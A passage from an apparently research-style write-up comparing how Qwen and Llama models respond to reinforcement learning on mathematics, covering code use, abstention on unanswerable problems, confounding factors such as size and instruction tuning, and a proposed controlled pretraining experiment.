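The general-purpose Qwen model responded almost exactly as Llama did. It already used code in 92% of its responses, but was right more often without it. When reinforcement learning improved this model, it was mostly by reducing the use of code. The right behaviour to amplify therefore depends on the particular model as well as its family.

Abstention on unanswerable mathematics can also differ more between two Qwen models than between a Qwen model and a Llama model. After training on the mix with 10% unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended 15 points apart, while the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended 72 points apart. In *Abstain-R1*, the untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained much less often than the 7-billion-parameter one, with Llama in between.

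Several other differences can therefore pass for a difference between families:

- Size affects what training can amplify. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards.
- Models come from different generations. The TIAR experiment compares a Llama from 2024 with a Qwen from 2025.
- Instruction tuning can change the response to training. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, it gained much less than the base version. The Llama model in that comparison was also instruction-tuned.
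- Extra mathematical training can set one Qwen model apart from another, as the Python test shows.
- Prompt format can hide or reveal an ability. The official chat template lowered the scores of Qwen's base models, while a more detailed prompt made reinforcement learning more stable for a mid-trained Llama in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### The missing comparison

A proper test of the hypothesis would change the pretraining text and keep everything else the same. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with web text provides a model for this. Researchers could take base versions of Qwen and Llama of the same size and similar age, and continue pretraining each on one of three collections of newly written word problems:

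- incomplete problems, each followed by an explanation of what is missing, mixed with solved complete problems
- only complete problems with solutions
- complete and incomplete problems, with "I don't know" attached to some of each at random

Each collection would have the same number of tokens and a similar style. The random replies would show whether a general readiness to abstain is enough to speed up learning.

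Before reinforcement learning, the researchers would measure each model's abstention and false abstention rates with the repeated sampling proposed earlier for base models. They would then run GRPO several times on each model, with the same problems and reward. They would mainly measure how many steps each model needs to reach a given gap between the two rates, and would also check how many of its abstentions are justified.

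If the explanations of missing information speed up learning in both families and the random replies don't, that will directly support the hypothesis. Qwen and Llama might still learn at different speeds when their starting rates are equal. To find out why, the researchers could train both on the same stored responses, as in the OLMo-2 experiment. Any remaining difference would have to come from how each model learns rather than how often it samples an abstention.
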